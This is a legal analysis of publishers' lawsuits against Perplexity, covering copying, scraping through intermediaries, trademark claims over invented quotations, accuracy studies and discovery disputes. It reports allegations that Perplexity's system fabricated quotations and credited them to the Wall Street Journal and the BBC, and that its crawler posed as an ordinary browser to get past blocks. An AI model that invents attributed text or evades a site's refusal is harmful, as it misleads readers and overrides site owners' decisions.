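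Perplexity's statement to Cloudflare that it does not store information for future use can describe only part of its system. In a March 2026 brief in Reddit's lawsuit, Perplexity (2026) said that its answer engine uses retrieval-augmented generation "to index publicly available content on the internet". Perplexity's source code and storage records are more likely than any outside test to show which articles it indexed.

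The distinction also doesn't explain why the visitor was disguised. Perplexity has a declared agent, Perplexity-User, for fetching pages on a user's behalf, and Cloudflare had blocked it by name. A visitor that poses as an ordinary Chrome browser gets past the site owner's refusal. Perplexity answers that an AI assistant does what its user could do by hand, and that blocking it would create a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on a person's choice of tools. This argument has some force for free pages but much less for a paywalled Journal article, which the user could not have opened without paying.

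### Why ignoring robots.txt is not infringement

A crawler does not infringe copyright merely by ignoring robots.txt. The file is a request about visiting pages, while infringement depends on what the crawler copies. A crawler that ignored the file but collected only sports scores would not infringe copyright. Obeying robots.txt does not rule out infringement either, because a crawler could still copy a Post column from a licensee's website that had no restrictions.

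Some publishers have therefore sued under a different law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and CNET, made this claim against OpenAI, alleging that its crawler had ignored robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein, who sits in the same New York court as Failla, dismissed the claim in December 2025. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) describes the decision as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation and quotes its central passage. A crawler can get past robots.txt without unlocking anything, and Stein wrote that the file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn.

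Ziff Davis tried to amend the claim to allege that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its bot to bypass robots.txt because compliance was hindering its employees' work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile. He reasoned that robots.txt itself controls nothing, because it stops a bot only if the bot's maker has chosen to make it comply.

The robots.txt file may still be useful to Dow Jones and NYP Holdings as evidence. Perplexity would find it hard to argue that a publisher had silently agreed to copying if the publisher had used the file to tell crawlers to keep out. If Perplexity knowingly worked around that instruction, the publishers would also have better grounds for calling the copying wilful.

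### Text from intermediaries

Perplexity may be able to obtain a website's text without visiting the site, as Reddit alleges in a suit it brought on 22 October 2025 against Perplexity and three companies that collect data from the web. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), Reddit wrote to Perplexity in May 2024 demanding that it stop using Reddit's content without a licence. Perplexity replied that it did not train models on that content and would respect Reddit's robots.txt, but its citations to Reddit then increased forty-fold. Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting the posts from Google's results pages, which display excerpts under a licence between Reddit and Google.

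Reddit created a test post that, it says, only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's content. Reddit compares the test to marking banknotes and argues that Perplexity or a supplier must have scraped (automatically copied) the text from Google's results.

That inference is strong if the post was closed to everyone else, but the complaint describes only one post and does not explain how Reddit kept other visitors out. The test is better evidence of where the text came from than the Cloudflare and WIRED tests, because it points to a particular intermediary. But a forum post may be only a few lines long, while Google's results pages normally show just a short excerpt from a newspaper article. Excerpts might explain why Perplexity's system could invent quotes from a Journal article it had just summarised, but not how a user obtained the complete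 Mets column.

Reddit identifies the likely supplier as SerpApi, a Texas company that sells data from Google's search results. SerpApi listed Perplexity as a customer on its website. Google's records, which Reddit obtained by subpoena, indicate that SerpApi and the two other scraping companies opened about three billion results pages containing Reddit material in the first 13 days of July 2025. That figure covers all their customers, so it doesn't show how much Perplexity received. SerpApi denies Reddit's allegations and says it has lawfully used publicly available search data for eight years.

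Perplexity first asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, arguing that merely buying scraped data does not violate section 1201, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reported. In its March brief, Perplexity called the test post a "single instance" and said that Reddit was speculating about who had scraped what. It added that even if Reddit had guessed correctly, SerpApi was the company that got past Google's defences. The brief's discussion of the test post offers no other explanation of how the text reached Perplexity.

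On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out his reasoning, which depends on SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep bots away from its results pages. SearchGuard tests visitors with challenges, such as CAPTCHAs, that people can pass and automated programs normally can't. Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not "control access" to pages that anyone may read. Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to its residents but not to other visitors. Robots.txt is different because a bot can ignore it without defeating any barrier.

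Engelmayer also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches through SerpApi's tool. He dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims because federal copyright law displaces them, but let a civil conspiracy claim proceed. He later allowed part of Reddit's case against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company, to proceed, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

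Engelmayer was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he did not find that Perplexity did any of this. A federal judge in California dismissed similar section 1201 claims in a suit Google filed against SerpApi in December 2025, because Google had not described the terms of its licences. Engelmayer distinguished that decision because Reddit had described what its agreement required Google to protect.

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings have brought no claim under section 1201. If they added one, the Journal's paywall would be a more promising basis for it than robots.txt, because a paywall blocks people who haven't paid from reading the article.

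The newest suits are against Brave Software, a supplier with its own browser and search engine. The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan on 2 November 2026, and the Chicago Tribune, the New York Daily News and the Orlando Sentinel filed a separate complaint the same day. Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* that the newspapers accuse Brave of copying their articles and selling access to them to AI companies, including Anthropic and Perplexity. They call Brave a "dealer" in scraped news, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Perplexity is not a defendant in these suits.

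If the newspapers are right, Perplexity could obtain a story without sending a crawler to the newspaper's site, and the newspaper's logs would record only Brave's visit. The Dow Jones complaint's allegation about third-party crawlers under Perplexity's "direction and control" does not obviously cover a search company that crawls the web for its own purposes and sells the results to several customers.

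Buying the text from Brave would not excuse storing it in Perplexity's own index. But if Perplexity sent Brave a new search for each question and kept none of the text, the stored copies would be Brave's, and the first count would apply to little that Perplexity did.

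## False attribution and the trademark claim

In their third count, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings allege that Perplexity's system harms them by inventing text and crediting it to them. A reader who sees The Wall Street Journal's name beside an invented quotation may believe that the Journal printed it. If this happens often enough, the name also becomes a less reliable sign of careful reporting. The publishers say this hurts them with the people they most want to reach, news readers who might use Perplexity instead of the newspapers' own sites.

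Both parts of the claim rest on the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law. Subsection (a) of 15 U.S.C. 1125 covers confusion, and subsection (c) covers dilution. The tests differ enough that the publishers could win on one and lose on the other.

### The confusion test

Under section 1125(a), the publishers must show that they own a valid mark, that Perplexity used it in commerce without their consent, and that the use is likely to confuse consumers about the origin, sponsorship or approval of what Perplexity offers. They should have little trouble showing that they own valid marks. Dow Jones lists registrations going back to 1944 and NYP Holdings to 1989, and both describe their marks as "incontestable", a status that rules out most attacks on a mark's validity.

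Confusion is harder to prove. Courts in New York usually judge it by eight factors from a 1961 case, *Polaroid v. Polarad Electronics*. They look at the strength of the owner's mark, the similarity of the two marks, how closely the products compete, and whether the owner is likely to enter the other company's market. They also consider any actual confusion, the defendant's good faith, the quality of its product, and the sophistication of the buyers.

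Several of the factors courts use to assess trademark confusion favour Dow Jones on the invented quotes attributed to the Journal. The newspaper's name is a strong trademark, Perplexity's answer used that exact name, and both companies supply news. But the complaint does not identify any ordinary reader whom the quotes misled. The factors also fit this case awkwardly, because judges designed them for disputes between two companies with similar brand names, and Perplexity does not call itself the Journal.

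Perplexity replies that citing a newspaper doesn't imply affiliation with it. Bloomberg Government linked this reply to The New York Times, but Perplexity probably made it in the Dow Jones case, since its answer to the Times was not yet due. The reply is convincing on affiliation. A footnote in a history book doesn't suggest the cited author endorsed the book, and people who open Perplexity know they are not on the Journal's website.

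But section 1125(a) also covers confusion about origin, and the publishers have a better argument there because readers take the quotes for the Journal's own words. Perplexity could reply that its product is the whole answer, which everyone knows its system wrote. A newspaper that misquotes another has made an error and should print a correction, but few people would say it had sold a counterfeit of its rival.

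The outcome may therefore depend on whether a court treats the invented text as a separate product sold under the newspaper's name. Perplexity's answer about the Post's August article fits that theory better than the Journal quotes do, because a real opening with an invented continuation is fairly close to a counterfeit, whereas the quotes look more like misquotation.

### The dilution test

Dilution law protects only famous marks, which the general public across the United States must widely recognise. The Journal should meet that standard easily. The Post is more likely to face a dispute over whether its mark is famous, although it has one of the country's most visited news sites.

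Dow Jones and NYP Holdings plead dilution by both blurring and tarnishment. Their blurring theory, the weaker of the two, is that Perplexity's users come to associate the newspapers' names with its output in general, including the text it makes up. Blurring normally happens when someone puts a famous name on an unrelated product, so that the name brings two things to mind. But Perplexity's system uses the name "The Wall Street Journal" to refer to the newspaper itself. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit rejected a dilution claim because eBay had used Tiffany's name to refer to Tiffany's jewellery and not to any product of its own.

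Tarnishment fits the facts better. *Tarnishing One's Reputation*, a discussion of this case by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes it as associating a famous mark with inferior or unsavoury products. A fabricated quotation is inferior to a real one, and the publishers say their marks stand for journalism that several people have drafted, checked and edited. Perplexity can still cite *Tiffany*, and the statute also exempts news reporting, news commentary and the use of a mark to refer to its owner. That last exemption does not apply when a company uses the mark to designate the source of its own goods. The dilution claim therefore raises the same dispute over whether the invented text is Perplexity's own product with the Journal's name on it.

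### The Cohere ruling and other decisions

Fourteen news publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes and the Guardian, have brought a similar claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They allege that when a user asked Cohere's model, Command, for a particular article with retrieval switched off, it often produced invented text under the publisher's name. On 13 November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon, who sits in the same New York court as Failla, let the trademark claims proceed. Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* (2025) calls this the most novel part of her ruling.

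Cohere first argued that it had not used the marks in commerce, because its customers pay for access to a model regardless of what it writes, and each answer is produced once, for one user. McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, replied that Cohere allegedly showed the marks to people using a free online trial meant to win paying customers. She also accepted that false attribution could divert traffic and subscriptions from the publishers, because people who trust an answer have less reason to visit the source.

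That reasoning would help Dow Jones, because Perplexity's free version may also win paying subscribers. Perplexity has promoted "reliable sources" on its website, telling users that citations from trusted news outlets back every answer. Although a false attribution is not itself an advertisement, Perplexity does use respected names to sell its service.

Cohere objected that the publishers had not described anyone who was actually confused. McMahon held that they didn't need to at that stage, and that she could skip the *Polaroid* factors because the marks in Command's answers were identical to the publishers'. She thought confusion especially likely because publishers had publicly announced licences with other AI companies. News Corp's deal with OpenAI and Perplexity's revenue sharing with other publishers could likewise lead a user to assume that the Journal had an agreement with Perplexity.

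Cohere's third defence was nominative fair use, which lets anyone use a brand's name to identify the brand's product if they don't imply an endorsement. Cohere said it used the publishers' names only to identify the articles users had requested. The publishers replied that this reasoning would let anyone sell handbags as Chanel when Chanel had not made them. McMahon agreed with the publishers and called theirs "a classic passing-off claim". She doubted that nominative fair use applied but left the final decision for later.

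Cohere also argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as a model's answers. This is the objection that naming a source is ordinary speech, and it has some support in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision. Dastar had repackaged an old television series and sold it as its own. The court refused to extend trademark law to disputes over who gets credit for creative work, since that would create a kind of extra copyright. McMahon read *Dastar* narrowly, as a case about a company that put its own name on someone else's material. Cohere allegedly put someone else's name on its own material, which is the traditional wrong in trademark law and also what Dow Jones alleges against Perplexity.

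The Cohere ruling is a limited guide to the Perplexity case. McMahon assumed that the publishers' allegations were true, her decision does not bind Failla, and the Cohere publishers brought no dilution claim. Command also made up whole articles without retrieving any documents, whereas Perplexity normally retrieves documents and links to them. Perplexity can therefore argue that readers who doubt a quote can click the link to check whether it is real. But the Journal's links lead to a paywall, so readers who don't subscribe can't do so.

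Judge Stein's decision of 15 December 2025 in the OpenAI litigation fills part of the gap on dilution. According to Barry Sookman, Stein accepted that a company can plead dilution where an AI system puts its famous mark on output that contains none of its content. *Trademark infringement and AI* (Sookman, 2025) reports that a British court found Stability AI could be liable for trademark infringement because its image generator had reproduced Getty's watermarks in response to prompts. A watermark on a generated picture is closer to a false brand label than a newspaper's name in a sentence is.

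Other publishers have brought wider versions of the claim against Perplexity. The New York Times objects to both invented text and undisclosed omissions from its articles. Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster object to Perplexity displaying logos and source panels beside wrong information, according to Reed Smith's *Citation frustration*. The omission theory seems the riskiest of these, because every summary leaves something out.

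### How often Perplexity misattributes news

Dow Jones and NYP Holdings allege that Perplexity "not infrequently" attributes false information to them. They also allege a "high probability" of misrepresentation when someone asks about their publications. Their complaint gives only two such answers as examples, but researchers outside the case have tested much larger samples.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. They checked the answers to all 1,600 queries, 200 per tool, by hand.

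Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version got 37% wrong, compared with 94% for xAI's Grok 3. Perplexity Pro identified more excerpts correctly than the free version but also made more errors, because it declined to answer less often. Perplexity did not respond to the researchers' request for comment.

The Tow Center's 37% figure is easy to misuse in this lawsuit. The researchers gave the tools real text and asked for its source, whereas the publishers complain about invented text attributed to a real newspaper. The error count also includes answers that named the right publisher but gave the wrong link. The researchers ran each query only once, warned that repeating it would probably produce different answers, and acknowledged that ordinary users may not search this way.

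A larger study, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is closer to the publishers' complaint. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant produced each one. They called a problem "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

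EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives Perplexity the best overall score of the four, with a significant problem in 30% of its answers, against 76% for Gemini. Perplexity's rate for sourcing problems was 15%. The most relevant results concern direct quotations:

| Assistant | Answers with quotes | Significant quote errors | Errors that cited the broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
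| Copilot | 190 | 8 (4%) | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 28 (11%) | 17 |
| Perplexity | 311 | 33 (11%) | 28 |
| Gemini | 290 | 59 (20%) | 39 |

Perplexity quoted more often than the others, and when it got a quotation badly wrong, it nearly always cited the broadcaster that was marking the answer. One example closely resembles the Journal answer. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity included a "Key Quotes" section with a city council statement that appears to be invented and a reworded remark by a union leader, both linked to BBC articles. The BBC had not asked for quotes, so Perplexity could not easily blame a leading prompt.

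The 28 answers were about 4% of Perplexity's 681, which supports "not infrequently" better than "high probability". The rate for the Journal could be higher, because the broadcasters removed their technical blocks during the test and Perplexity may see less of a paywalled article. It could also be lower, because telling the assistants to use a particular broadcaster gave them more chances to misquote it. The markers might also have been strict, because they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were told to use.

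In similar tests by the BBC, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. Perplexity's sourcing improved, but its accuracy did not. The comparison is rough because the BBC used Perplexity Pro in the first test and the free version in the second. The Tow Center found more errors in Pro, so the change of version might explain some of the improvement.

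Two tests from August 2026 had mixed results on a related problem, whether AI models repeat false claims. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models still repeated misinformation after it had published corrections. Neither test measured false credits to a newspaper, so they can't update the 2025 figures. The 93.9% factual accuracy that Perplexity's website claims for one of its "Deep Research" modes, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, also can't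 update them.

### From errors to confused readers

An accuracy study can show that Perplexity's system puts false words under a newspaper's name. Section 1125(a) also requires likely consumer confusion, and tarnishment requires likely harm to the mark's reputation. The broadcasters' journalists spotted the errors by checking each answer against its sources, which could take hours. This suggests that ordinary readers would miss many of them, but the study did not test what ordinary readers believed.

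*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, the Journal's name makes an invented quote more believable. Most readers may not discover the mistake, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

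The BBC also surveyed 2,000 people in the UK about errors in AI answers. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* reports that people don't blame only the AI company. EBU and BBC note that 42% of adults in the same research said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. This is the best available support for tarnishment because it connects an AI's mistakes to the newspaper's reputation. But the respondents were in another country and were predicting their own reactions to errors in general. A reader who already knows that chatbots invent things might blame Perplexity alone.

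McMahon could let the Cohere claims proceed without proof of this kind because that case was at its earliest stage. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings have reached discovery and will need evidence about their own readers. Companies in trademark cases often commission a survey in which one group sees the disputed material and a control group sees a corrected version. Here, the first group could read Perplexity's answer with the invented Journal quotes and say who they thought wrote the quotes. Letters from readers asking the Journal about stories it never ran would also help, because they would show actual confusion outside a survey.

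## Court orders on where the case is heard and what Perplexity must disclose

Perplexity holds most of the evidence that Dow Jones and NYP Holdings still lack, including its index, logs and source code. The publishers can get this evidence only through a court with jurisdiction over Perplexity, and in February 2025 the company argued that the Manhattan court had no jurisdiction over it. Judge Failla rejected that argument on 21 August 2025. Since then, the parties have mainly disputed how much evidence Perplexity must disclose.

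Failla was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she took the publishers' allegations as true and did not decide whether Perplexity infringed anything. Perplexity had asked her to consider whether the claims themselves were sound for only ten of the copyrighted works. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports the outcome correctly, but its title is misleading because the publishers make no claim about training.

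### Why New York has jurisdiction

A plaintiff can sue a company over almost anything in the states where it is incorporated and has its headquarters, which for Perplexity are Delaware and California respectively. In any other state, the claim must have some connection with what the company does there. New York's "long-arm" statute lists several sufficient connections, and Failla found two of them.

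One ground for jurisdiction is doing business in New York, provided the claim arises from that business. According to the publishers, Perplexity had registered to do business in the state, had an office there, and employed a co-founder there as its chief strategy officer. Its website had a page called "Discover New York with Perplexity", and its Instagram account showed a Times Square billboard congratulating the company on answering 250 million questions in a month. New Yorkers could also buy Perplexity Pro on the website. A site that only displays information would not give a New York court jurisdiction, but a site that sells a service can if the company aims it at people in the state.

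Perplexity addressed these contacts one at a time and argued that none had much to do with copying newspaper articles. It said that most of the engineers who worked on the index were in San Francisco, that the "Discover New York" page was for visitors from out of town, and that somebody else had paid for the billboard. Failla considered the contacts together. She noted that, by Perplexity's own account, its New York engineers were largely responsible for back-end infrastructure, which included maintaining the website that delivers the answers. The test is also lenient, because a claim fails it only if the claim is "completely unmoored" from the company's business in the state.

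The publishers were weakest on their second count because they had not shown that any user in New York had received their text from Perplexity. Some judges in the same court have required proof of an actual sale in the state, but Failla followed others who ask whether such sales are likely. She relied on the advertising and on Perplexity's "Campus Strategists", students who promoted the product at New York colleges in return for free Pro accounts.

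The other connection is a wrongful act elsewhere that causes an injury in New York. Perplexity had said it built its search engine mainly in San Francisco and kept its servers in Northern Virginia, so Failla treated the alleged copying as an act outside the state. She then had to decide where a copyright owner is injured by online copying.

New York's highest court had answered that question in 2011, in Penguin's case against a website that had uploaded four of the publisher's books. It held that a New York copyright owner suffers the injury in New York. It reasoned that copies on the internet are available everywhere, which makes the harm hard to place anywhere else, and that infringement also weakens the incentive to write and publish. Two years later the Second Circuit limited that reasoning in *Troma Entertainment v. Centennial Pictures*. A New York film company had lost two potential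 licensing deals in Germany, and the judges thought the loss had happened there.

Failla found the Perplexity case closer to Penguin's. The publishers say that anyone with an internet connection can get their articles from Perplexity, and that they lose readers and advertising as well as licence fees. She also thought that a company whose website invited people to "Skip the Links" should have expected consequences in New York.

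That comparison treats Perplexity much like a site that uploads pirated books, and the company will contest it if the case reaches trial. Failla also wrote that the inputs matter because they "cause" the website to produce answers that reproduce or closely summarise the publishers' work. The publishers could quote this against Perplexity's attempt to separate inputs from outputs. The remark shouldn't carry much weight, because she was deciding whether the claims had a link to New York and had heard no argument about volitional conduct.

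Perplexity called itself "an early-stage startup with limited resources for cross-country litigation". The publishers answered that the company had recently raised $500 million at a valuation of $9 billion. Failla found that the burden of defending a case in New York was not a reason to give up jurisdiction.

### Why the case did not move to California

A federal judge who has jurisdiction may still transfer a case for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and "in the interest of justice". Perplexity asked for a transfer to the Northern District of California, where the publishers could have sued.

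Failla considered nine factors and found nearly all of them neutral. Each side had witnesses near its preferred court. The documents were electronic, both sides could afford to travel, and judges on either coast can apply federal copyright law. She gave little weight to the publishers' statistics showing that cases finish sooner in New York.

Only two factors counted for much in deciding whether to move the case to California. The place where the main events happened slightly favoured California, because Perplexity mainly develops its index there. That mattered less for the trademark claim, since judges in New York look at where a company sells the infringing product, and Perplexity sells nationwide. The publishers' choice of court favoured New York, and that choice gets considerable weight when plaintiffs sue in their home state. Moving the case would only have shifted the inconvenience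 from Perplexity to the publishers.

Perplexity also relied on the forum selection clause in its terms of service, which sets where users must bring disputes. It argued that the publishers had accepted the clause by using the product to generate the sample answers in their complaint. Failla replied that Perplexity had not shown that it had reasonably communicated the clause, that the clause was mandatory, or that it covered these parties and claims. She added that the publishers had used the service only to investigate possible infringement and were not "users" in the general sense.

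This point could matter to other plaintiffs because a newspaper can hardly describe an AI product's answers in a complaint without using the product. If using it bound the newspaper to the product's terms, AI companies could choose the court for most suits about their outputs.

### Why ten late registrations could stay

The publishers' first complaint covered 326 works, all already registered with the Copyright Office. They registered ten more during the case and added them in the First Amended Complaint of December 2024, bringing the total to 336.

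Perplexity asked Failla to dismiss the ten additions. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that a copyright owner can't sue until the Copyright Office registers the work. Perplexity argued that a plaintiff therefore can't amend a complaint to add a work that was unregistered when the suit began.

Judges disagree about this. Those who dismissed such claims were mostly dealing with plaintiffs who had sued over unregistered works from the start and tried to fix the mistake later. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings made no claim about the ten works until they had registered them. Failla adopted the practical reasoning of a 2024 decision from her own court, *Neu Productions v. Outside Interactive*. If she dismissed the claims over the ten works, the publishers could file a second suit over them and then ask to combine it with the first, which would waste everyone's time.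 She acknowledged the concern that plaintiffs might sue early and add registrations as they arrived, which would make the Supreme Court's rule a formality.

Ten works out of 336 is a small addition, though copyright damages can depend on the number of works. The list matters more for discovery, because it gives the publishers specific texts to look for in Perplexity's records.

### Source code

American discovery rules let each side demand material relevant to a claim or defence if the burden is proportionate to the needs of the case. When the publishers asked in October 2025 to inspect Perplexity's source code, the company objected on both grounds. In Quinn Emanuel's *Dow Jones & Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), a letter to Failla, Perplexity's lawyers said that the code was irrelevant because nobody accused the company of copying software. They also said that its engineers would have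 to hunt for the parts that read websites, because Perplexity had no central repository and did not label those parts as "web scraper" code.

Perplexity offered technical documents about the product's architecture instead of its source code. Its lawyers cited Viacom's copyright suit against YouTube, in which a judge of the same court refused in 2008 to let Viacom inspect source code because it could learn how the program worked by other means. The publishers feared that Perplexity might have "curated" the documents to hide "bad facts". Perplexity called this speculation, but the publishers had a sensible reason to want the code, since a description of a system can be out of date or leave out exceptions.

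Perplexity's lawyers also told the judge in the letter that Perplexity passes relevant text to other companies' language models and does not use those models "as a source for content". If so, the Mets column came from retrieved text and not from a model's memory. But the statement can't be true of every answer, because a model presumably supplied the five invented paragraphs about the Post's August article. The lawyers added that Perplexity does not possess the code of third-party scrapers, so even a complete inspection would not show how an outside supplier collected an article.

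Failla set a telephone conference for 24 November. She said the publishers seemed to have come to her before they finished negotiating, and told both sides to keep talking. They eventually agreed on the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Source Code Protocol* (2026), filed on 20 January.

The code is kept on two computers with no network connection, normally at the San Francisco office of Perplexity's lawyers. Only lawyers and up to six approved outside experts may inspect it, during business hours. They must leave their phones outside, and they may take notes but may not copy code into them. They can ask for printouts of about 500 pages for each version, with no more than 25 consecutive pages. Perplexity's lawyers may watch from another room but may not listen.

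The protocol sets rules for inspecting Perplexity's source code but does not specify which parts Perplexity must open. It defines source code to include configuration files and revision histories. A revision history could show when Perplexity wrote its guardrails against verbatim copying and whether it changed them after the publishers complained in July 2024. The public may never see what an inspection finds, because any court filing that quotes the code must be under seal. Nobody may use the code in another lawsuit, so each publisher that sues Perplexity has to arrange its own inspection.

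### Documents and founders' emails

The publishers also wanted internal documents going back to 1 January 2022. Perplexity offered to start at 1 August that year. In a second letter on the same day, Quinn Emanuel said the company had first worked on a tool for turning ordinary questions into database code, and had conceived the answer engine only in October 2022. The publishers thought documents about the change of business would be "highly illuminating".

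The two sides also disagreed about whether Perplexity should search the files of Andrew Konwinski, a co-founder who had held the title of president. Perplexity had agreed to search the files of its three other founders, but said Konwinski had never taken part in daily operations. The publishers suspected that he had written to investors about matters the other founders' files would not cover. Failla put both questions on the agenda for the November conference, but press coverage does not include the outcome of either.

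On 20 March 2026 she refused the publishers' request for documents on how Perplexity measures and optimises its product's performance. According to *Publishers Can't Get Performance Docs From Perplexity* (Weld, 2026), her reason was that further talks about search terms, the keywords lawyers use to pick relevant documents out of a company's files, were unlikely to produce results. That stated reason is practical and does not imply that the subject was irrelevant.

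The refusal may still have deprived the publishers of useful evidence. A company's choice of measurements can show what it wants its product to do. If Perplexity's staff had counted it as a success when a user read an answer without opening any links, the publishers could have cited that to argue that the answers replace their articles. But the documents would have helped Perplexity if its staff had tracked how many readers it sent to news sites.

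Failla was more receptive in July, when she granted the publishers' request for the personal Gmail correspondence of the founders Denis Yarats and Johnny Ho. MLex reported that she did so because there was evidence that both had used personal accounts for company business, and because they appeared to have difficulty remembering it. Early emails could help establish whether Perplexity knowingly copied protected work, which the publishers need to show for wilful infringement. The order only stops Perplexity from leaving out business emails because the founders wrote them from personal accounts, and doesn't suggest that the emails contain evidence of such knowledge.

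### Index snapshots and user-activity logs

The largest disclosures are copies of the index and the user-activity logs. According to Minerva26, Perplexity first produced two snapshots of the index, totaling more than 300 terabytes, and over 100 terabytes of logs. The publishers asked for more logs, and Perplexity objected to the burden. Moreno reported that in April 2026 Failla found the burden proportionate to the needs of the case and ordered seven more months of logs. Failla also tied the relevant period to the dates of the publishers' copyright registrations.

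The amount of data the April order covers is unclear. Minerva26 puts one day of Perplexity's logs at about 20 terabytes. At that rate, the first 100 terabytes would cover only five days, and seven months would come to more than 4,000 terabytes, about ten times everything Perplexity had produced before. The first batch may have included only some of the logs, or the logs may have been smaller in earlier years.

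A snapshot of Perplexity's index is the most direct evidence for the first count. The publishers can search it for the text of their 336 works and see whether Perplexity stored whole articles, opening paragraphs or nothing. None of the outside tests of Perplexity's crawlers could show this. But Perplexity updates the index continuously, and a snapshot captures only one moment. An article stored in June and deleted in July would not appear in an August snapshot.

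The logs cover activity over a period of time. For each query, Perplexity records what the user asked, how the system retrieved and ranked material, what instructions it sent to the language model, and what answer the user received. If a log also preserves the retrieved text, it could show that Perplexity used an article no longer in the index, or that it fetched a page for one user and never stored it.

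### Britannica's suit and its narrower order

Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster have obtained similar data in their own case, filed on 10 September 2025. Law360's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* lists the case in the same court, before Judge Jennifer Rochon. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) describes much the same process as the Dow Jones complaint and alleges that the answers are often "verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions". Reference works keep their value longer than news does, so the two cases could produce different evidence about lost readers.

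Perplexity gave Britannica the original Dow Jones snapshots and logs without a dispute. In May 2026 Britannica asked for ten more months of data. Perplexity first proposed to share the cost, then argued that the burden was too great. Magistrate Judge Cave, who handles discovery in the case, agreed that the data was relevant but not that Britannica needed all of it. She ordered one more snapshot and six more months of logs, which Perplexity must host for Britannica's experts to inspect. She based the period on the registration dates, as Failla had done. Most of Britannica's and Merriam-Webster's registrations took effect between April and December 2025.

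The party that produces evidence normally pays for producing it. Cave found good reason to shift some of the cost to Britannica, but capped it at the $6,000 a month Britannica had already offered. Perplexity had weakened its own argument by first telling Britannica informally that hosting the data would cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month, then putting the figure in the hundreds of thousands without explaining the change. Cave viewed the higher figure "with considerable skepticism". Kelly Twigger, who wrote the Minerva26 account, suspects that the first estimate left out the cost of extracting the data from deep storage. That is plausible for data on this scale, but Perplexity had not given the judge that explanation.

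Logs are also central evidence in the OpenAI litigation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and news articles. Similarly, if Perplexity strengthened its guardrails after the publishers complained, its later logs would contain less copying than users received in 2024. The publishers therefore need logs from before and after any such change.

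### What logs can show that test queries cannot

The logs contain questions from ordinary customers, unlike the publishers' test queries. They could show that some customers received answers containing long passages of an article, or that such answers almost never occur, which would help Perplexity.

Logs can be used to explain individual answers as well as to count them. The records for the August article in the Post might show whether the language model received the full text or only the 139 words that it reproduced correctly. For the trademark claim, experts could compare the quotations in a large number of answers with the articles those answers cite. This would give them an error rate for the Journal itself, so they would not need to rely on one from a study of public broadcasters.

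How much a sample of logs can prove depends on its size. Suppose experts draw 10,000 answers at random and find no verbatim copying. The true rate could be zero, or just low enough that the sample missed every case. If a proportion *p* of all answers contain copying, the chance of finding none in 10,000 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no copying less than 5% of the time.

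Three in 10,000 sounds negligible. At the 250 million queries a month on Perplexity's 2024 billboard, it would still allow about 75,000 answers a month with verbatim copying. Larger samples lower the bound in proportion:

| Random answers checked, with no copying found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Most copying it allows in 250 million answers |
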